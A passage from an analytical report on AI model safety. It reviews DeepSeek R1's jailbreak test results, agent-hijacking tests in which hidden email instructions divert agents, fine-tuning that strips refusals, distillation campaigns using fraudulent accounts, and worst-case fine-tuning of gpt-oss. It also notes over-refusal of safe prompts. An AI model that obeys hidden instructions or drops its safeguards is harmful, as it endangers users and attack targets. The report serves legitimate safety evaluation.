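The first version of the R1 paper, from January 2025, described the harmlessness reward but included no safety tests. The version that *Nature* published in September 2025, after peer review, included a detailed safety report. DeepSeek must have done at least some of this testing after releasing the model, because the safety report compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and takes some scores from a public leaderboard as of April 2025.

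The safety report also describes DeepSeek's "risk control system", a system-level safeguard on its official service. The system checks each user's query against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation, along with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards, to V3, the chat model DeepSeek built from the same base as R1. The system can then retract the reply.

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from discrimination to crime, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. It then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates and tested the models again. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

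| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek concludes that R1's inherent safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That seems accurate for direct questions but not for jailbreaks. The comparison does put R1 at a slight disadvantage, because the figures for other companies' models include the effect of any safeguards those companies add outside the model.

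V3 is a better comparison because it has the same base and developer as R1. With jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe replies more than twice as often as V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and asks whether training for reasoning is responsible. It may be, but the two models also went through different final stages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of a short safety stage. In either case, DeepSeek didn't fully carry over V3's safe behaviour to R1, although it had all the data, staff and code that produced V3.

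The risk control system made up for most of this. With it, only 4.3% of replies to jailbreak prompts were unsafe, but 87.3% were rejections. The system doesn't come with the weights, but DeepSeek printed the full review prompt in its report and recommends that companies hosting R1 build something similar. A late-comer with a second model to run the reviews could copy this safeguard in an afternoon or so.

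### Red-teaming and government tests

Outsiders had started testing R1 long before DeepSeek published these figures. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. R1's unsafe answers were also clearer and more detailed, while many of o3-mini's were borderline. But the researchers tested a beta version of o3-mini, and they didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the same guardrails for the public release.

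FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, studied how easily someone could remove the refusals altogether. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune. Their method, jailbreak-tuning, trains a model on harmful questions and answers with a jailbreak phrase in each prompt, then uses the same phrase in testing.

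They scored the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether a model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its help is. Before the fine-tuning, all the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, every model scored above 80%. The DeepSeek model's training set had 1,500 harmful examples and as many harmless ones, while the sets for GPT-4o and Claude had only 100 harmful examples each.

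So once customers could fine-tune the models, the earlier developers' trained refusals were no more durable than the late-comer's. The earlier developers could still filter their models' outputs, however. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter would have stopped their attack on the closed models, although not a more sophisticated attack. DeepSeek can't filter the outputs of downloaded copies of R1.

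For this work, FAR.AI tested the full R1 only with about a dozen jailbreak prompts and did not fine-tune it. It found the model somewhat less robust than the others, particularly for non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own results in September 2025, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1, and compared them with three closed US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

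CAISI tested the models for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

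The announcement is openly political. The US commerce secretary calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in it, and CAISI was following a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models. There is still good reason to believe the jailbreak result, because DeepSeek itself measured a jailbreak success rate of 85.9% without the risk control system, using different questions and an earlier version of the model.

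The hijacking result is harder to check against DeepSeek's own publications, because its safety report doesn't include a hijacking test. The omission is understandable, since the original R1 couldn't use tools and so made a poor agent. But it shows how a late-comer's safety work can fall behind its product. Safety training on harmful questions doesn't prepare a model to read a stranger's email safely, so a developer that adds this ability also has to add new safety work.

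### The distilled models

DeepSeek made its six smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on the same 800,000 examples it had used for R1. It left out reinforcement learning, including the safety reward. The fine-tuning transferred R1's capability very well. The 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

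*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of the six models with that of the Qwen and Llama chat models of the same sizes. The team, from the telecommunications company China Unicom, used a Chinese benchmark with two parts: multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and risky questions that a model should decline to answer.

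| Model family and size | Risky content recognised: chat model | Risky content recognised: R1 student | Harmful replies: chat model | Harmful replies: R1 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0% | 66.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 69.2% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
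| Llama 70B | 87.4% | 82.6% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The China Unicom team concludes that distillation harmed safety, but its results are mixed. Four of the six distilled models were worse at recognising risky content, and all six were worse at recognising discrimination. However, four gave fewer harmful replies than the chat models, and refusal rates changed little, ranging from a fall of 4.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.6.

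The comparison also has a problem because the team treats the chat models as the students' starting points, while DeepSeek's report lists plain base models for five of the six. Those base models hadn't gone through their developers' chat training, so they had little refusal training to lose. For these five students, the table compares the effect of Alibaba's or Meta's full chat training on a base model with the effect of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples on the same model.

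On that reading, the students did rather well, refusing risky questions about as often as the chat models without any safety stage of their own. Their training examples probably included some cautious answers, perhaps among the roughly 200,000 that weren't reasoning problems, some of which came from V3's training data. This would fit the laboratory finding that a student learns to decline when its data include prompts that call for refusal.

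Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from a chat model, so it is the only one that allows a true before-and-after comparison. Its score for recognising risky content fell by almost five points, but its harmful replies fell by half. Part of that improvement may come from DeepSeek's Chinese examples rather than from anything related to safety, because Llama's original training included comparatively little Chinese.

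*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), by researchers at two University of California campuses, points more clearly to a loss of safety. It found that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the safety-trained model it was built on, as one would expect, since fine-tuning tends to erode refusals. It also found that the reasoning of R1 models raised more safety concerns than their final answers, even though DeepSeek's safety reward had covered both.

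### Adding refusals afterwards

Within months of the R1 models' release, several groups tried to make them safer using published methods and fairly small sets of examples. These attempts are a direct test of whether a late-comer can train a model to refuse harmful requests with little effort.

SafeChain, one of the earliest, trained R1's distilled models on about 40,000 prompts with safe reasoning and safe answers. RealSafe-R1 (2025) used about 15,000 prompts. It instructed R1 to reason about the risks of harmful requests and refuse them, then trained the distilled models on the results. STAR-1 (2025) used only 1,000 carefully filtered examples, in which the model reasons from written safety policies, much as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. It reported an average safety improvement of 40% over four benchmarks and an average loss of 1.1% on reasoning tasks.

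The RealSafe-R1 paper compares its 8-billion-parameter model with SafeChain's. On direct harmful requests from StrongREJECT, where 0 is best, RealSafe-R1 scored 0.00 and SafeChain 0.19. On the 2024 AIME, RealSafe-R1 scored 50.57% and SafeChain 40.48%. DeepSeek had reported 50.4% for the unmodified distilled model from which both were built, so RealSafe-R1 seems to have kept its mathematical ability, while SafeChain may have lost about ten points. On the easier MATH-500, neither shows a loss. The comparison comes from RealSafe-R1's own developers and the baseline from DeepSeek, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

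RealSafe-R1 refused dangerous prompts more often than the original models did, but it also refused more safe prompts that merely look dangerous. A company that sells an assistant would quickly notice these unnecessary refusals, and they may be a stronger reason to limit refusal training than any loss in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, a telephone company, worked on the largest scale, retraining all six student models and the full 671-billion-parameter R1 on about 50,000 examples. They mixed reasoning problems in with the safety data because they expected that safety data alone might damage reasoning. Refusal rates on their benchmark rose by 18.39%, and harmful replies fell by 1.45%. They report no significant decline in mathematics, science or coding, and they released the models for anyone to use. Their paper appeared in March 2025, two months after R1.

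On this evidence, it is easy to train a model to refuse direct harmful requests. Even the 50,000 examples China Unicom used are about 6% of what DeepSeek used in one stage of R1's training, and the methods are public. R1 also already contained most of the safety knowledge, since it could write the refusals used to train RealSafe-R1.

It is much less clear that a late-comer can make its model resistant to attack this way. RealSafe-R1 got its perfect score on unmodified prompts. FAR.AI's models also refused nearly every direct request at first, and training on a few thousand examples was enough to undo that. None of these repairs would prevent someone from doing the same to the repaired model.

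The repairs needed few resources, which also makes it harder to blame R1's weaknesses on a lack of them. DeepSeek had labelled 106,000 prompts for its safety reward, far more than any of the repairs used. It could not simply have followed the repair methods, which came out after R1, or deliberative alignment, which OpenAI had described only a month before the release. But it could have run its jailbreak tests before releasing the weights and seen how badly R1 did without the risk control system, and if it did run them, it released the model despite the results.

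### DeepSeek V4 Pro

R1's results are now old, and DeepSeek has since released several generations of models. In spring 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, another open-weight model, and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the US frontier. That evaluation covered only capability, as did the cyber exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reports that V4 Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

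The most recent official evidence on V4's safety comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which used V4 as one of several comparison models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, was probably more robust against agent hijacking than the other open-weight models tested. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, though still many more than the US models did. So DeepSeek no longer has the best safeguards even among Chinese developers.

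It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the models themselves, because CAISI ran V4 from downloaded weights without system-level safeguards but tested the US models with theirs switched on. This matches how people can use each model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. The tests also differ from those of 2025, so comparing the results doesn't measure DeepSeek's progress.

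DeepSeek has probably made some progress at refusing direct requests for harmful help. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI asked V4 Pro for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every plain request (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). They then tried three kinds of low-skill attacks, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

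One of the attacks, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4 Pro without any changes. A regression test like OpenAI's would have caught this, and such a test is easy to copy because it doesn't require access to anyone else's weights or outputs. DeepSeek either didn't run such a test on V4 Pro or released the model despite the result.

Struppek and colleagues sent their prompts through DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could have put a safeguard around the model. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, the company's risk control system stopped nearly all jailbreaks. Either DeepSeek doesn't apply such a system to API customers, or the system doesn't work against these attacks.

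## The distillation campaigns against US models, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek describes R1's safety training as its own work, but US officials say the company took some of the model's skill from American models. These officials and several US companies have accused seven other Chinese developers of the same practice, and often add that the resulting models lack the originals' safeguards. If the accusations are true, the developers used distillation on a far larger scale than any of the laboratory experiments and chose for themselves what to ask the American models for.

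### The accusations

In 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After the release, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, OpenAI told lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic claimed that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

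In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the accusation for the government in a memo. Anthropic then accused Alibaba in June, and in September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report with a chapter on distillation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the seven companies Anthropic accuses: Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The June figure below comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* and the September figures from Infobae.

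| Announced | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | no dates given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | no dates given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no dates given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
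| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so one can't add those figures together.

In the same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also published a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). This advisory names six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not accused. It claims that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

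OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The company logged 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation.

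### Evidence and denials

Nearly all the evidence is account records that only the accusers can see. In its February post, Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of supposedly separate customers to switch so quickly together.

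OpenAI's attribution is weaker. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the operators were connected, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and it didn't say how many attempts had succeeded.

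The agencies' advisory has an obvious dating error. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7, also on the list, came out a month after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their dates would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

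One of the advisory's more important claims is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report. The agencies write that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model on general release at the time. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and that case seems to be Z.ai's. The agencies may have unpublished information from Anthropic or another source, or they may have got this wrong too. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable data could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training. The July campaign against OpenAI's models is even weaker evidence about K3, because the largest bursts of requests came after K3's release.

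Moonshot denied in July creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. The Chinese government has also rejected the accusations. Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said that it had not included such text on purpose.

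A counter-charge is that US firms distil Chinese models, and some do. CTGT, for example, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher in its censorship test. But DeepSeek lets anyone download that model, so CTGT didn't need false accounts, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

The accusers have a clear interest in the matter. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the US government to act, and that Trump officials have threatened sanctions on Chinese companies in response. Anthropic also cites distillation to defend export controls on chips. It argues that the progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on US models, and that people are wrong to take this progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

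Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, objects to the term "distillation attack", which Anthropic uses throughout its post, because it makes an ordinary training method sound like hacking. He has a point. These campaigns differ from ordinary distillation in using false identities and evading access rules, and the companies wrote most of those rules themselves. In November, OpenAI extended its rules so that customers who want to build rival models may no longer use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data.

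Even so, large-scale distillation of US models almost certainly took place. Google also reported it, and the shift in MiniMax's traffic is strong evidence for at least one campaign. It is unclear how much of the traffic was distillation, because Chinese laboratories also used Claude as an ordinary tool. Infobae reports that Alibaba, for instance, used it to build internal training infrastructure, so the totals may include some everyday programming.

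### What the campaigns asked for

In February Anthropic reported that all three campaigns targeted Claude's most distinctive skills, which it listed as coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out long tasks). Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek targeted reasoning on a range of tasks, and had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that Claude could serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning. The agencies' advisory also lists legal work, creative writing and customer-service conversations as targets.

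Anthropic's example of a typical prompt is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Such data contain few refusals, because Claude has no reason to refuse a data analysis problem. If Claude did refuse one by mistake, the copier would have good reason to delete the reply, since it would be useless as an example of good analysis. As in the laboratory experiments on harmless questions, a student model trained on the remaining data has no examples from which to learn when to refuse.

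Using a model to grade a student model's answers might pass on slightly more of its safety learning. The Frontier Model Forum warns that copiers can ask a model to explain its whole method of evaluation, including how it weighs different factors. If the grading model gives weight to caution, a student trained on its scores could pick up some of that caution. But the copier writes the rubric, and caution about weapons has little relevance to a rubric for code.

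Anthropic found that DeepSeek did use Claude to collect examples of one kind of restraint, political caution. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer away from these subjects. A company could collect examples of caution about weapons in the same way, but none of the accusers reports that any company tried.

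A developer copying Claude gets a broader sample of its behaviour if it doesn't choose the prompts. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of those customers may well have asked for something harmful, in which case Moonshot would have received Claude's refusal. The forwarded requests were also subject to Claude's refusal training and Anthropic's classifiers, though the customers thought they were using a Chinese model. DeepSeek forwarded requests too, but from users of coding tools, who probably ask for little that Claude would refuse.

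In all of these cases, system-level safeguards stay with the earlier developer. If a classifier blocks a request, the copier receives only an error or a short notice. Account bans slow the copier down, though Anthropic says new accounts quickly replace the banned ones. AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, which limits how strict such checks can be.

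The safeguards do affect which skills a copier can get. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up when Fable's defences proved harder to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. In this case the late-comer didn't acquire the earlier developer's safeguards, but those safeguards still kept it from copying some of the dangerous capability.

As another defence, the agencies recommend that US companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the data less valuable. This could also make distilled models less safe, because they might pick up faults that their developers don't know to look for.

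### Offensive skills from defensive work

Blocking dangerous requests is less useful if a student model can learn dangerous skills from harmless ones. OpenAI tested this in an internal study, which it published in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). The teacher, a model roughly as capable as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries of it that ordinary users see. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

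OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores for the largest budget, which allowed a student about 520,000 tokens on the test.

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact reasoning |
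|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | after fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

After fine-tuning, the student model trained on the exact reasoning generally did better than the one trained on summaries. After reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest token budget. With about 16,000 tokens, it scored 13.6% on ExploitBench, while the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%.

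OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills, but the results only partly support this. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 percentage points, nearly four times the advantage that the exact reasoning still gave at the end. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that after such training, data easily available from current APIs improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. Still, OpenAI found that the exact reasoning gave an advantage at large budgets, which a serious attacker would probably pay for.

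Both students could write exploits after learning from defensive work, which may be the more important result for safety. The teacher had no reason to refuse any of its tasks, so refusal training could not have prevented this. It isn't clear how much of the skill came from the teacher. Measuring this would require a third student trained with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher.

### Kimi K3

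The accusers' claim that distilled models lack safeguards is a prediction about finished models, and Kimi K3 is the best available test of it. Anthropic's post first makes the claim without qualification, then says only that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards. OpenAI's version is closer to this weaker claim, which is easier to defend because a late-comer can always add its own safeguards.

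A week after K3's release, the British and American government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as helping "without pushback". Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the institutes presumably used a hosted version, which could have had filters outside the model.

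K3 was capable at cyberattacks, though well behind the best US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network on its own if someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

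These results fit the accusers' claim but don't show that distillation is the cause. Moonshot denies that it made K3 this way, and a company that trained a model entirely on its own data and never built cyber safeguards would get the same result. The assessment also covers only cybersecurity and gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether K3 would help with a biological weapon.

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The US models then did the same kind of exploit work as K3, and did it better, so their own refusal training evidently didn't prevent it either. For ordinary customers, who get the US models with the safeguards on, much of the difference in safety between K3 and these models probably comes from the safeguards, which are separate from the model itself. A developer couldn't have copied them by training on Claude's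 answers, however carefully it chose its prompts.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 failed at the hardest tasks. US companies try to block advanced exploit work on their public services, so a developer that distills their models can collect few examples of it, as Z.ai seems to have found. But K3 may just be a weaker model.

### How much distillation contributed

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' AI development. Others on the same side give it a smaller role. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it part of the reason for China's rapid progress. CNAS argues that it helps China remain a fast follower. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* mentions experts who think distillation alone can't explain the pace of Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek.

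Distillation on the scale attributed to Alibaba can't have supplied most of a model's general knowledge. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in the first stage of training V3. Exchanges in agent work can be much longer, but even ten times as much text would be only about 10% of that amount.

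Later stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek turned ordinary Qwen models into strong reasoners with 800,000 examples, and MiniMax alone had over 13 million exchanges with Claude. But the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would have been a modest addition to its training data, though they could have mattered more if DeepSeek used them mainly for grading.

It is also unclear how much a stronger teacher adds to what a company could do alone. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning have reached conflicting results. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, the full report on CTGT's censorship test, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that a model trained on its own outputs did as well in financial reasoning as one taught by the stronger DeepSeek model.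 That result covers one narrow subject, in which the student may already have had most of the necessary knowledge. A teacher probably helped more on long coding tasks, where Claude was well ahead.

The less a company depends on distillation, the harder it is to blame distillation for its model's missing safeguards. A company that can run its own reinforcement learning for code can also run it for refusals, as DeepSeek did for R1. Even a company that distills most of its model's coding skill from Claude still decides what other data to add and which tests to run before release. Before releasing K3, Moonshot could have tested whether the model would write exploits on request.

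## gpt-oss and attempts to ship safety inside open weights

A company that copies a closed model learns about the model's caution only from text. An earlier developer that releases its own weights can include much more of its safety work in them. OpenAI tried this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI had delayed the release in July to run extra safety tests.

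### What OpenAI did before the release

OpenAI first reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, from the training data, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests, using deliberative alignment and its other current methods.

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of a release by how often the model refused harmful prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object that this measures the released model, while a determined attacker would alter it first. They therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger version, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

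OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They also gave this attacker OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers would have. They trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, another to answer biology questions using a web browser, and a third to solve hacking puzzles, using 264 of the kind set in security competitions. They skipped AI self-improvement, the remaining category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they thought gpt-oss was nowhere near dangerous in that area.

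For comparison, OpenAI ran three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) on the biology tests. The closed comparison model was its own o3, which it had judged to be below the framework's High threshold. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

### The results and the decision to release

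The fine-tuning made a clear difference in biology. On a test of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy scored above the approximate baseline for human experts. The fine-tuned copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

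On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than R1-0528 with browsing. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests another open model came close to the unmodified gpt-oss.

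The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance. It solved slightly more professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. None of the models tested succeeded in the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management or giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. Removing refusals could not improve the results either, because the original gpt-oss had never refused on these tests.

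Wallace and colleagues concluded that even a well-funded attacker would probably not get gpt-oss past the High threshold, because it stayed at or below the level of o3. They also concluded that the release would add only a little to what people could already do with open models. Both conclusions contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

For biology, the second conclusion is better supported, because the team fine-tuned only its own model. Similar training would probably have improved the Chinese models too, so the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. The first conclusion depends on how far o3 was below High. That gap may have been small, since in July OpenAI had treated another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution. The team also says it may have underestimated a real attacker because its specialist data were limited, its tools were simple, and it didn't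 try adding back the documents that had been filtered out.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

The zero on the biology questions shows that refusal training left the relevant knowledge in gpt-oss's weights. The model had acquired that knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and refusal training only taught it when to withhold it. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training, which takes far less data and computing than teaching the model biology. OpenAI's team got refusals down to almost nothing while keeping the model's general ability.

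Only one attacker has to do this work, because anyone can share an altered copy. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have since appeared.

Some researchers have tried to make trained safeguards harder to undo. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have so far defeated all such methods within several hundred steps of further training. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. A late-comer that builds on gpt-oss can also accidentally remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

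### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid this weakness by ensuring the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology the same month OpenAI released gpt-oss. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing power, so they built a two-stage filter. A simple program first checks every document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then screens out unsuitable documents from the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the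 computing power needed to train the model.

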